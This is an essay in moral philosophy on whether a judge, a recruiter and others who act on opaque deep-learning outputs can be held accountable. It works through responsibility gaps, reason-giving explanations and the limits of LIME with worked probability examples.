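# Moral accountability and opaque AI: can people understand their own part in decisions made with deep learning?

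## What accountability requires a person to know, and what opacity hides

A person is morally accountable for her conduct when it is fitting to demand that she explain it, and to blame or praise her for it. Philosophers since Aristotle have tied accountability to knowledge, holding that a person who could not have known what she was doing generally has an excuse. Deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), complicates that tie. A deep-learning system takes in data such as a photograph, a job application or a court file and returns a label, a score or a text. People then act on the result, usually without being shown what it is based on.

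A judge may give a longer sentence because a program rated the defendant as likely to offend again. She knows that she is lengthening the sentence and that she is following a score. But she may have no way to find out what raised the score, and so whether she is responding to the defendant's record or to the neighbourhood he lives in. It is then unclear how much of her decision she can answer for.

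### Causing, being liable, having reasons

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible": having the duties of a role, causing an outcome, having the capacities of a responsible person, and being liable for what happened (cited in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

Causing an outcome is the easiest of these to separate from accountability. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is to blame. A small child can cause harm without being blameworthy at all.

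Legal liability and accountability can each exist without the other. Under strict liability, a court can order a manufacturer to pay for damage its product caused without finding anyone at the firm at fault, and much blameworthy conduct, such as breaking a promise to a friend, is legal.

Being able to give one's reasons comes closer to what accountability requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" for the everyday expectation that people will answer why-questions from others, such as why they were late or why they turned down a job, and they treat blame separately as "culpability". Yet a person may give her reasons and still be unable to explain what she did. The judge can say that she wanted to protect the public and trusted the score. That explains why she followed the score, but not why this defendant deserved more time in prison than the last one, which he would want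 to know. Accountability in the full sense includes that explanation too, along with the blame or praise that may follow it.

### The two conditions of responsibility

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that a responsible action must originate in the agent, and that the agent must not be ignorant of what he is doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts from these two requirements, which philosophers now call the control condition and the epistemic condition. A person is responsible only if she had enough control over what she did and knew, or could have known, what she was doing and why it mattered morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions because it counts the causal link to the outcome and the freedom to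 choose separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition, and a few deny that there is a distinct epistemic condition. The orthodox view is that the two conditions are distinct and both necessary.

Suppose a man flips the light switch in his hall and, because of a wiring fault, the current runs into the next house and kills his neighbour. Several descriptions of his one action are true: he flipped a switch, turned on a light, sent current through a faulty circuit, and electrocuted his neighbour. He flipped the switch freely. His excuse is that he knew his action only under the first two descriptions, and no evidence available to him pointed to the others. His family can fittingly ask him why he turned on the light, but it would not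 be fitting for anyone to blame him for the killing.

Philosophers say that to be morally responsible for an act, a person must be aware of it "under an appropriate description". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe for this requirement and gives its own example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameless if he thought the button was a light switch, and also if he knew what it did but had no idea that Mary was on the treadmill. So a person can know a lot about an act and still be unaware of it under the appropriate description, which has to include the fact that makes the act matter.

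To connect his act with his values, John has to grasp which values are at stake, how the act affects them, and what else he could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as awareness of moral significance, of consequences and of alternatives, and there is a dispute about each:

- **Moral significance.** Some philosophers hold that a wrongdoer must believe that the act is wrong. For others it is enough that he is aware of the features that make it wrong, for instance that it will injure Mary.
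- **Consequences.** Some require foresight of the very harm that came about, a broken arm, while others settle for foresight that someone might get hurt. Writers usually ask what the person could reasonably have foreseen, rather than what he did foresee.
- **Alternatives.** Neil Levy holds that people deserve blame only if they believed that they had other options and understood what those options meant. Carolina Sartorio denies it.

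A criminal case shows that, at least in law, a person can be accountable for an act they understood only in general terms. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, recalls the trial of the runner Oscar Pistorius, who in 2013 fired through a closed toilet door at night and killed his girlfriend, Reeva Steenkamp. He admitted that he fired on purpose but said he had believed a burglar was inside. A court first convicted him of culpable homicide, for negligence. By 2016 the conviction was for murder, on the ground that he had meant to kill whoever was in the room, which did not require him to know who it was.

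Most of these philosophers also require something weaker than knowledge in the strict sense. Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man was not justified in believing the chemist, so strictly speaking he does not know that the powder is arsenic, but he is no less to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers tend to analyse the required awareness as true belief, largely for this sort of reason.

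Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If John threw away the booklet that explained the equipment, or ignored a warning sign above the button, he is to blame for not knowing, and so is indirectly responsible for what happened to Mary's arm. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Michael Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy argue that John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. In the second case, the same question arises about an earlier act, and the chain can end only at an act the person knew was wrong. Few chains end that way, so on this view most people who do wrong in ignorance are blameless.

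Most philosophers think an argument with that result must contain a mistake. William FitzPatrick holds that a person is to blame for her ignorance when she could reasonably have been expected to do better, given her abilities and circumstances, but failed to because of vices such as laziness, arrogance or incuriosity. She can be to blame even if she didn't notice that she was being lazy. Alexander Guerrero holds that someone who is merely unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead with it.

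### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought learning machines into this debate in 2004. He argued, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, that human responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings is very hard, perhaps impossible, for people to predict and control. When such a machine does harm, there may be no one who meets the conditions of responsibility, although it seems that someone should answer for the harm. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and saw it as a dilemma in which society can give up either learning machines or human responsibility for what they do.

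Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that such gaps are neither new nor always a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but object that the comparison assumes people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges, when it is unclear how far this is possible.

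Their own proposal is that "the" responsibility gap is at least four gaps, one for each form of responsibility.

| Form of responsibility | What it consists in | How AI can open a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blameworthiness for wrongdoing, given intention, knowledge or control | Prediction and control become harder, so wrongdoers have new legitimate excuses, as after a crash of an automated car that no individual could foresee or prevent |
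| Moral accountability | A duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, in some circumstances | The people who use a process cannot explain it, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A duty of public agents to explain their actions to a public forum | Discretion moves to IT experts and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work the public can hardly scrutinise |
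| Active responsibility | A duty to promote and achieve goals and values that society shares | Designers and users are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable or unmotivated to fulfil it |

The moral accountability gap, in their fuller account, is a reduction in people's capacity to make sense of their own behaviour and to explain its "logic" to one another. They attribute it to opaque algorithms and complex autonomous systems that stand between people and what they do, to a lack of incentives or institutional settings that would encourage people to explain themselves, or to both. The gap is thus a matter of degree, and making a program fully understandable would not close it in an office where nobody is asked to explain their decisions.

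The judge's predicament also bears on the culpability gap, since it is doubtful whether we can blame someone who cannot tell what she did. But it differs from the situation Matthias described, in which a gap arises because nobody could foresee what the machine would do. The judge sees the score before she acts on it, yet she doesn't know what it is based on.

### Why a deep network is hard to read

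A deep network consists of simple units in layers. The first layer receives the data and the last one delivers the result. Each unit multiplies the numbers x₁ … xₙ from the layer before by weights w₁ … wₙ, adds up the products and another adjustable number b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

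Developers choose a network's architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but not the final values of its weights. In that sense, as Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. In older, rule-based AI, experts wrote the decision tree and could say what each branch was for, whereas nobody chose the value of a given weight for a reason.

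Printing out a network's weights does not help much in understanding its decisions. Developers can usually do this, yet Zednik observes that they are often the first to ask for an explanation. The weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one depends on the others and on the input. Deep networks also learn to represent abstract properties of the things in their data, but these properties do not correspond neatly to single weights. A property may be represented by a pattern across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Someone who wants to know whether a risk score tracks poverty therefore cannot find out by looking for a single weight that stands for poverty.

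This difficulty can be partly overcome. Zednik reviews techniques for identifying which parts of an input affected an output and which units respond to which features, and even in 2019 he wrote that new ones were appearing almost daily. But techniques in a laboratory don't help a judge who has only the score.

### Opaque to whom

Opacity is a relation between a person and a system. Zednik and Müller both build on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition for computer simulations, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. What is relevant depends on who she is. In Zednik's example of a bank that uses a program to assess the risk of loans, the clerk who enters applications has to know what the fields mean, and the engineer who maintains the program has to know about the variables between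 input and output.

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) distinguishes three reasons why people may not know what an output rests on. An owner may keep an algorithm secret to protect its intellectual property or to stop people from gaming it. Most people lack the technical training to follow an algorithm even when the owner publishes it. And some machine-learning systems are so large and complex that even experts in the field cannot follow them. More than one of these obstacles can apply in the same case. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the risk scores that one program had given to 7,000 American defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the investigation also showed that judges did not fully understand how the program arrived at its probabilities, in part because the algorithm was proprietary.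 Even if the algorithm had been published, the judges would still have lacked the training to follow it.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the people affected do not know how a system reached its output, but the institution that runs it knows or could find out. Under standard opacity, the "black box" of most discussions, the experts do not know either, and may be unable to find out even with research. Deep opacity concerns data rather than the depth of a network. Nobody can know what a body of data may reveal once someone invents a new method of analysis or combines it with other data, which is why people have managed to identify individuals in datasets that the publishers thought anonymous. The judge's difficulty is shallow if the vendor could explain the score, and standard if it could not. This difference matters because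 the epistemic condition concerns what a person could have known, and in the shallow case somebody could have told her how the score was reached.

Hayes and colleagues use the idea of moral transparency to describe how much a person would have to learn. Something is morally transparent to an audience when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to them, and is enough for them to explain how it supports or conflicts with the values and goals in question. The audience matters because an auditor may see things that the public does not. Hayes and colleagues grant that deep-learning algorithms may never be completely transparent, but say people may still be able to verify that such a tool respects a value like fairness from its purpose, its training data, its results for different groups and the procedures around it.

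Müller similarly argues that a person who asks a decision-maker "why?" is asking for reasons that justify the decision, and that a causal history of the computation would not satisfy her. For the purposes of accountability, then, an output rests on the considerations that counted for and against it, and on how strongly each counted. If the judge can learn these, she does not need the arithmetic.

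### The argument from opacity

Aristotle lists the instrument a person is using among the things that person may be ignorant of. Later philosophers have often ignored this item, but Coeckelbergh applies it to AI. He argues that a judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the system produced it does not know her instrument well enough, and so in a sense does not know what she is doing. He does not excuse her for this, and he adds that she owes an answer to the people her decision affects.

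Others have drawn a conclusion about accountability itself from the same ignorance, and the philosopher Kevin Baum and colleagues have defended reasoning of this kind. With "user" for the person who acts on a system's output, it runs as follows:

1. A person is morally accountable for an act under a morally relevant description only if she knew, or could have known, that the act fell under that description.
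2. When a user acts on the output of an AI system, whether her act falls under the morally relevant description depends on what the output rests on.
3. The system is opaque to the user: she does not know, and cannot find out, what the output rests on.
4. So the user neither knew nor could have known that her act fell under that description (from 2 and 3).
5. So the user is not morally accountable for the act under that description (from 1 and 4).

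The conclusion leaves the judge accountable for lengthening a sentence and for following a score, because she knew she was doing both. If the premises hold, she is not accountable for punishing a man for the neighbourhood he lives in, even if she did so. She may still be indirectly responsible for it, for instance because she should never have relied on a score whose basis she could not learn.

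## A recruiter who follows a biased ranking

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith make this argument in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) through the imagined case of Herbert, a human resources manager who has long made hiring decisions competently. His company gives him a decision support system that ranks applicants and recommends whom to keep in the running, but the decision remains his. April, a Black woman, applies for a management position. The system ranks her low because of her race and gender, and Herbert rejects her because the system recommends it.

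Herbert justifiably believes that the ranking system is free of such biases, because a trustworthy organisation has accredited it. He can read April's application and see her rank, but he has no way to find out how the system got from one to the other.

### What Herbert knows

Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. Rejecting her and discriminating against her are the same act under two descriptions, just as flipping the switch and electrocuting the neighbour were in the faulty wiring case. But he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her or treating her unfairly. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination, and that he is not indirectly responsible either, because his ignorance of the bias is not his fault.

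The argument changes little if discrimination requires a prejudiced motive. In that case Herbert doesn't discriminate, since April's race played no part in his own thinking. The morally important description of what he did is then that he put a biased ranking into effect, and he could not have known that either.

If an explanation showed him that April's race and gender had lowered her rank, he would know that following the recommendation would be discriminatory. Often the system will instead rely on proxies, which are facts that look innocent but correlate with race, such as April's college, hobbies and zip code. Baum and colleagues think an explanation that included these would still help. A recruiter who sees that a zip code counted heavily may wonder whether it belongs to a mostly Black neighbourhood, and can check how the system ranked similar applicants from elsewhere. He may not become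 certain, but he can know that his decision may well be discriminatory.

Whether an explanation of the ranking would help the recruiter recognise its bias depends on what he knows about the neighbourhood. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024), which examines a racially biased algorithm for allocating healthcare, argues that people may have to look beyond a model to the society around it to understand its outputs. A recruiter new to the city could read an accurate explanation and see nothing wrong with the ranking.

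Baum and colleagues leave the decision to Herbert because a "human in the loop", someone who sees each recommendation and can refuse it, is at least a candidate for direct responsibility. If the system rejected April by itself, nobody would have made the decision, and the people who built or bought the system could at most be indirectly responsible. Baum and colleagues want such a person partly because people who can fittingly be blamed have an incentive to decide carefully. They also appeal to justice. If nobody is responsible, April is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, with no one to demand an apology from, even though many people had a hand in setting up and using the system that harmed her.

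### When Herbert disagrees with the system

In a fuller version of the story, Herbert has read the top ten applications himself and put April among his best three. She has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to choose her, and the system recommends three other people.

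Herbert knows that even accredited systems can have hidden bugs or biases, so the recommendation may be a mistake. But the system may also have picked up something he missed. Perhaps applicants with April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs, in which case the facts that impressed him together count against hiring her. He cannot tell which is true.

Baum and colleagues say that any decision the recruiter now makes is arbitrary, because he cannot weigh the system's reasons against his own. He wants the best person for the job, but he doesn't know whether keeping April in the running will help him get that person. He would have the same problem if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable. So his goals, good or bad, can no longer guide his decision. He may wrong April if he follows the system or harm his employer if he overrules it.

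They conclude that any company that keeps a human in the loop without giving him explanations faces a dilemma. When Herbert agrees with the system, or has conclusive reasons of his own, the recommendation makes no difference. When he disagrees and his reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation might improve his decision, but then he doesn't know what he is doing and cannot bear the responsibility the company put him there to bear.

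Both halves of the dilemma seem too strong. Herbert has better grounds for confidence when the system agrees with him. Suppose that he and the system each judge correctly four times in five whether to keep an applicant, and that their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64 out of 0.68). When they disagree, his choice isn't arbitrary if he knows that the system has usually been right when they disagreed before. The question of whether this kind of reliability can replace an explanation comes up again with doctors.

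A good track record does not give Herbert a reason that concerns April. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) explain why this matters apart from blame. Drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they argue that a moral duty binds people who could in principle change places and who share the reasons for it. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits has to accept that she would owe applicants the same if she worked at the bank. An AI system cannot change places with an applicant, so the duty remains with the employee who uses it. If the only reason the employee can offer for a decision is the AI's output, she is in their view acting as an instrument of the system.

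Herbert can give a slightly better answer than that, since he can say that the system is usually right. But he could say this to every applicant he turns down, and April wants to know why he turned *her* down.

A company might respond by changing what the system does. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues against using AI to largely replace people's decision-making and leave them to check its outputs. He thinks opaque systems can support even high-risk decisions in other roles, as long as people can still explain what they decided. Herbert, for example, might rank the applicants himself while the system looks for gaps and contradictions in their applications.

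### A hundred disagreements

How much an explanation would improve Herbert's knowledge depends on its quality. In an invented example, Herbert would keep 100 applicants whom the system would reject. The system is right about 70 of them and wrong about 30, and 10 of its errors are discriminatory. The explanations lead Herbert to suspect discrimination in 8 of those 10 cases, and wrongly in 5 of the other 90.

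| | Discriminatory | Not discriminatory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation raises a flag | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| No flag | 2 | 85 | 87 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Without explanations, all Herbert can know about any one of these applicants is that there is a 10% chance of discrimination. With them, the chance is 8/13, or about 62%, when there is a flag, and 2/87, or about 2%, when there is none. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, with D for discrimination and F for a flag:

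P(D | F) = P(F | D)P(D) / [P(F | D)P(D) + P(F | not D)P(not D)] = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.05) ≈ 0.62

If Herbert always follows the system, he decides correctly in 70 cases and discriminates in 10. If he overrules it whenever there is a flag, he discriminates in only 2 and decides correctly in 73 to 83, depending on how many of the five falsely flagged cases the system got right. So explanations that are far from perfect can help both him and the applicants.

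The value of a flag depends on how common discrimination is. If only 1 of the 100 rejections were discriminatory and the explanations were as accurate as before, a flagged rejection would have about a 13% chance of being discriminatory. Herbert may have no idea how common discrimination is in his case. Baum and colleagues point out that developers often cannot test for bias because their data do not include the relevant traits.

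Now suppose the recruiter does know the 10% figure, has no explanations, and follows the system anyway. Is he accountable for what he did in one of the ten discriminatory cases?

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a formal definition that gives an answer. An agent who performs action *a* is responsible for an outcome *O* if she had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and she believed that she could have avoided responsibility by acting otherwise. Beckers makes the last condition precise by means of the agent's own probabilities. It holds if some alternative *a′* would have made the outcome less likely:

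Pr(O | a) > Pr(O | a′)

It also holds if the two probabilities are equal but *a′* would have been less likely to *cause* the outcome. This covers a member of a firing squad who is certain the prisoner will die whatever she does. She is still responsible if she shoots, because she could have avoided being a cause of the death.

Suppose the outcome is that April loses her chance because of her race and gender. Herbert thinks the probability of this is 0.10 if he follows the system and zero if he keeps her in the running. The condition holds, so on this definition he is responsible whenever the bias was real. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is the difference in the probability of the outcome plus α times the difference in the probability of causing it, where α is the weight given to causing. Both differences are 0.10 here, so Herbert's degree is 0.10(1 + α). It would be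 about 0.62(1 + α) after a flag and about 0.02(1 + α) without one. An explanation would therefore change how responsible he is, but he was already responsible to some degree.

Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame. Beckers says that blame also depends on things such as how burdensome the alternatives would have been for the agent, and Herbert can point out that he would have been wrong 70 times if he had overruled the system every time. That may be a good defence, but it is weaker if he could have reduced the risk with little effort, for instance by asking a colleague to read the disputed applications without seeing the ranking.

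It seems right, then, to hold Herbert accountable for running the risk. April can fittingly ask why he accepted a one-in-ten chance of discriminating against her, and blame him if he has no good answer. Running that risk is less serious than discriminating knowingly, but he can still be accountable for it. The argument from opacity misses this because it is only about whether he could have known that he was discriminating. Baum and colleagues come close to conceding the point when they say that a recruiter who merely suspects a proxy is in a position to know that his decision may be discriminatory. A known risk of 10% also gives Herbert reason to suspect discrimination, though a weaker one.

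Herbert's excuse is therefore strongest when he doesn't know there is a risk. Eva Schmidt, one of the four philosophers, writes in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!* that algorithmic bias is widespread and that people may not always be able to detect it. A recruiter who has read this can still trust an accredited system, but he can't claim that he never thought of discrimination.

### Why reasons are better than counterfactuals

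If Herbert disagreed with a colleague, he would ask for her reasons. Baum and colleagues want him to be able to do something similar with the system. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that actually favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on. A person who eats spinach for the iron has a motivating reason even though spinach is not a good source of iron. An explanation of a recommendation should give the system's motivating reasons, because these may be mistaken and Herbert needs to find the mistake. Baum and colleagues use "reasons" here to mean pieces of information that play a certain role in producing the system's output, and they don't claim that the system is aware of anything.

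With such an explanation, Herbert can look for the source of the disagreement. It may be a fact he can check, such as whether April has more experience than the others, as he believes, or less, as the system's data indicate. Or the system may use the same facts as he does but give them different weights or roles. A fact can count for or against hiring someone, but it can also strengthen, weaken or cancel another reason. Baum and colleagues call a fact that cancels another reason a "disabler".

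In their example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school. Because of the bribe, the system gives April no credit for Yale in its ranking, and it also counts the bribe against her as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who in this version has low moral character, agrees that Yale no longer counts. But he sees the bribe as a reason to hire April, because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

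Suppose Herbert receives only the counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. The explanation is true, but it doesn't show what role the bribe played. For example, say an applicant needs 10 points, April has 8 without Yale, and Yale is worth 4.

| What the bribe does in the ranking | April's score with the bribe | Her score without it |
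|---|---|---|
| Cancels the credit for Yale | 8 | 12 |
| Counts against her (3 points) | 9 | 12 |
| Both | 5 | 12 |

The counterfactual explanation is the same in all three rows, although Herbert would accept the first treatment of the bribe and reject the others. With a reason explanation, he would know which row he is in. He might then conclude that the system undervalues good connections, or that the company needs someone who got into a good university honestly. Either way, he would know what he was doing and be responsible for it. The explanation enables a man with bad values to act on them knowingly, so that April can blame him, even if it does not make him a better person.

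According to Baum and colleagues, Herbert would have to do extra work to find out from counterfactual explanations what role each fact played. He could do some of this by asking for many counterfactuals. For example, he could ask what April's score would have been had she gone to a less famous university without a bribe. If that score is 8, the same as her actual score, the bribe has only cancelled the credit for Yale. But he would have to know which questions to ask, and a recruiter with a hundred applications may not ask them.

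### What a simpler model can miss

Obtaining the reasons is harder than describing what they should look like. Baum and colleagues admit that a network may have no reasoning process, that the process may be spread over its units in a way people cannot access, or that people could not understand it even if they had access. They reply that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify something much more complex but are still useful. If a network has no reasoning process, people can still interpret its behaviour from the outside.

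Their example of how to do this is LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. LIME explains one output at a time. To explain April's score, it makes many altered copies of her application, perhaps with another college or without the foreign language, and runs each copy through the system. It then fits a simple model to the resulting scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and gives more importance to copies that closely resemble the original. If *f* is the network, *x* is April's application and π*ₓ* measures similarity to it, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that makes

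L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

as small as possible. L is large when the scores from *g* differ from those of the network for applications like April's, and Ω is large when *g* is complicated. The weights in *g* serve as the explanation. A large negative weight on a zip code means that, among applications like April's, having that zip code lowered the score.

A weighted sum gives each feature a direction and a strength, which is part of what a reason explanation requires. But it has no term for a fact that cancels another reason, so it would not show that the bribe cancels Yale as a reason. It can also misreport a bias that affects only a combination of traits. Suppose a system subtracts 4 points from Black women and nothing from anyone else. If LIME used four copies of an application that differed only in race and gender, and counted them equally, the best weighted sum would subtract 2 points for being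 Black and 2 for being a woman. April's explanation would rightly make Herbert suspicious, though he would misunderstand the bias. But the explanation for a Black man, fitted to the same four copies, would also show a penalty of 2 points for his race, when he lost none. A local approximation can therefore produce false flags like the five in the example above.

Another problem is that many of the altered copies describe people who could hardly exist, such as a graduate with ten years' experience in a profession and no qualification for it. The network's scores for these copies may have little to do with how it scores real applicants.

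Babic and Cohen (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Explainability*. They call explanations of this type "fool's gold" and think it better to face the choice between a transparent model and one that may be more accurate. In a passage that the trade publication HealthExec quotes, Babic and colleagues point out that the simpler function only approximates the black box's outputs, and that decisions are still based on the black box. LIME shows Herbert what drives the outputs of a second model, which agrees with the first about applicants like April.

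This is a serious problem for Baum and colleagues, who require that a reason explanation refer to information that actually contributed to the recommendation. An approximation may not meet that requirement, but it can still be evidence of what produced the output. The numerical example suggests that Herbert can do much better with imperfect evidence than with none, provided that somebody has measured how often the flags are right. Without that measurement, he may be confident that he understands a decision when he doesn't. Even with it, he might not use the evidence well. Brand and Nannini cite studies in which explanations did not necessarily improve people's understanding of a system or their ability to work with it.

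### Whether other people can answer for it

Writing for the Lamarr Institute, Schmidt says that in some cases the people who built, accredited or bought the system can answer for what happened to April, because they are to blame for making or using a discriminatory system. But she and her colleagues do not think there will always be someone who is indirectly responsible in this way, so Herbert's own part still matters.

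When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find out who is at fault, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen the combined result. This is known as the problem of many hands. The developers may have tested for discrimination and found none, since a bias that affects only Black women may not show up in the overall statistics for women or for Black applicants. The company may have bought the system because it was accredited. Perhaps nobody could even have built a less biased system, and this one is fairer on the whole than any recruiter. In that case, April has still suffered discrimination, although the developers did nothing wrong.

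These cases show that indirect responsibility can be absent, but not how often it is. A company that never asked whether anyone had tested the system on combinations of race and gender is at fault, and Herbert's ignorance doesn't excuse it. Baum and colleagues accept this and say that they don't mean to absolve companies. They also accept that some responsibility gaps may be worth tolerating, for instance in automated driving, where there may be no time to hand a decision to a person and explain it.

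In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that there is no shortage of responsible people. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most philosophers would say the driver is not morally responsible, but he would behave appallingly if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the best explanation is that the driver is "strictly morally answerable". He caused a harm he had an obligation to guard against, and this is enough to entitle the parents to an answer, even though he was not at fault.

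Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to do what it requires. A parent who has a reason to take the children to the beach today but cannot do so has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, so the next best thing includes acknowledging his part, explaining what he did and assuring the parents that he took care.

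Many people meet the same conditions when an AI system does harm. Kiener includes those who only contributed to the harm, as long as they had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. One of his examples is discrimination by a hiring algorithm. Each person owes no less because others contributed too. For example, if two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible. Someone whose backup plan was never needed is not answerable, because he did not contribute. On this view, Herbert, the developers and the people who accredited the system all owe April an answer. In practice, nobody can hold all of them to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

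Kiener may well be right that Herbert owes April an answer, but he would not have to tell her much. The lorry driver can meet his duty by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control, and Kiener stresses that being answerable does not require a detailed account of what happened. April could receive such a reply from a dozen people and still not know why she lost the job. Opacity is also a bigger problem in April's case than in the lorry driver's. The parents know that their child is dead and who was driving, but April may never suspect discrimination and Herbert may never find out about it, in which case nobody will ask him for an answer.

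Answerability also leaves out blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed. If everyone involved answered to the people they had harmed, he sees no need for blame unless their answers revealed that someone was at fault. Baum and colleagues disagree. They think a victim of discrimination should be able to resent someone fittingly and call for sanctions, as well as hear an admission. But if nobody is at fault, it is hard to see who would deserve the resentment. April can reasonably want people to arrange such decisions so that somebody can decide knowingly, and giving Herbert an explanation would help.

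### Following guidance one does not understand

People often follow guidance they cannot assess. A patient takes the medicine her doctor prescribes, and a court may accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, defends this as a "division of deliberative labour" that lets people achieve more than they could by their own reasoning. Two children may both avoid getting burnt by staying away from a hot stove, one because she understands burns and the other because her parents told her to. The first is a "knowing conformer" and the second is a "mere conformer".

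Ferreira applies this to a bank manager who uses an algorithm to assess loan applications from businesses. The manager should lend to a business because it is likely to repay the loan. The algorithm compares the application with past ones, using details such as customer feedback that people would find hard to weigh. If it sorts the applications correctly often enough, the manager can play her part in lending money sensibly, even if nobody can explain its results. Insisting on understanding the results would mean giving up those benefits. By the same reasoning, Herbert should follow a system that is right in 70 of 100 disagreements.

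This is sound advice about how to fill jobs. But Ferreira assumes that the process achieves its purpose, while Herbert's process fails in some cases and he cannot tell which. Ferreira would judge an opaque process by its outcomes, which is a poor way to find a bias that doesn't show in the overall figures. Ferreira also admits that people who merely conform are bad at extending what they have learned to new cases. A manager who notices that customer reviews matter, but not how much, may give them far too much weight. Herbert could make the same mistake if he noticed that the system seemed to favour certain colleges.

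More importantly, Ferreira explains how people can act well within a process they don't understand, and expressly leaves aside who is responsible for what. One can accept the whole defence and still ask who is accountable for what happened to the ten applicants. Ferreira does say that developers of algorithms and their clients can be held to account for what they chose, such as the training data, the criteria and the algorithm's role. This helps April somewhat, but it concerns the system as a whole. Ferreira also makes an exception for practices whose purpose includes understanding, such as education and perhaps legal judgment. If applicants are entitled to have someone consider their merits, hiring may partly be such a practice.

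A related objection is that recruiters are opaque too. Herbert may have turned down many applicants because of a prejudice he was unaware of, and the reasons he gave afterwards may have had little to do with it. If a respected colleague, rather than a program, had told him to drop April and refused to say why, he would have been just as unable to know whether he was discriminating. If opacity excuses him when he uses a machine, it seems it should excuse him in this case too.

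The argument largely applies to a colleague's advice too, if she gives no reasons. But the colleague differs from the program in two ways. First, Herbert can press her for her reasons. Ferreira notes that people can at least in principle have this sort of discussion with each other, but not with an inscrutable algorithm. Second, if the colleague was prejudiced, April can blame her. When the advice comes from a program, there may be nobody behind it who discriminated knowingly or carelessly.

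The objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of what influenced the system, since nobody can give one for a human decision. Baum and colleagues ask only for the few considerations that mattered most. A colleague's stated reasons can be false, as can a chatbot's, but Herbert can compare his colleague's reasons with how she treated other applicants and ask her about the differences. His own hidden prejudices don't automatically excuse him either. A recruiter who never checks whom he has been rejecting has chosen not to learn something he could have found out about himself.

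### Compensation without blame

April might care less about who is to blame than about who will compensate her for her loss. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that people need different information to answer these two questions, and that an answer to one does not imply an answer to the other. If so, the claim that accountability requires understanding AI is too crude, because opacity may prevent people from assigning blame without preventing them from deciding who owes compensation.

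Whether Herbert is to blame depends largely on what he knew. A rule of strict liability could make his employer pay without anyone having to establish what he knew. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) mentions such rules as one way legal systems have come to compensate victims. The paper warns that where it is unclear who is accountable, people will see the harm an algorithm does as an unfortunate accident, and the victims will bear the loss.

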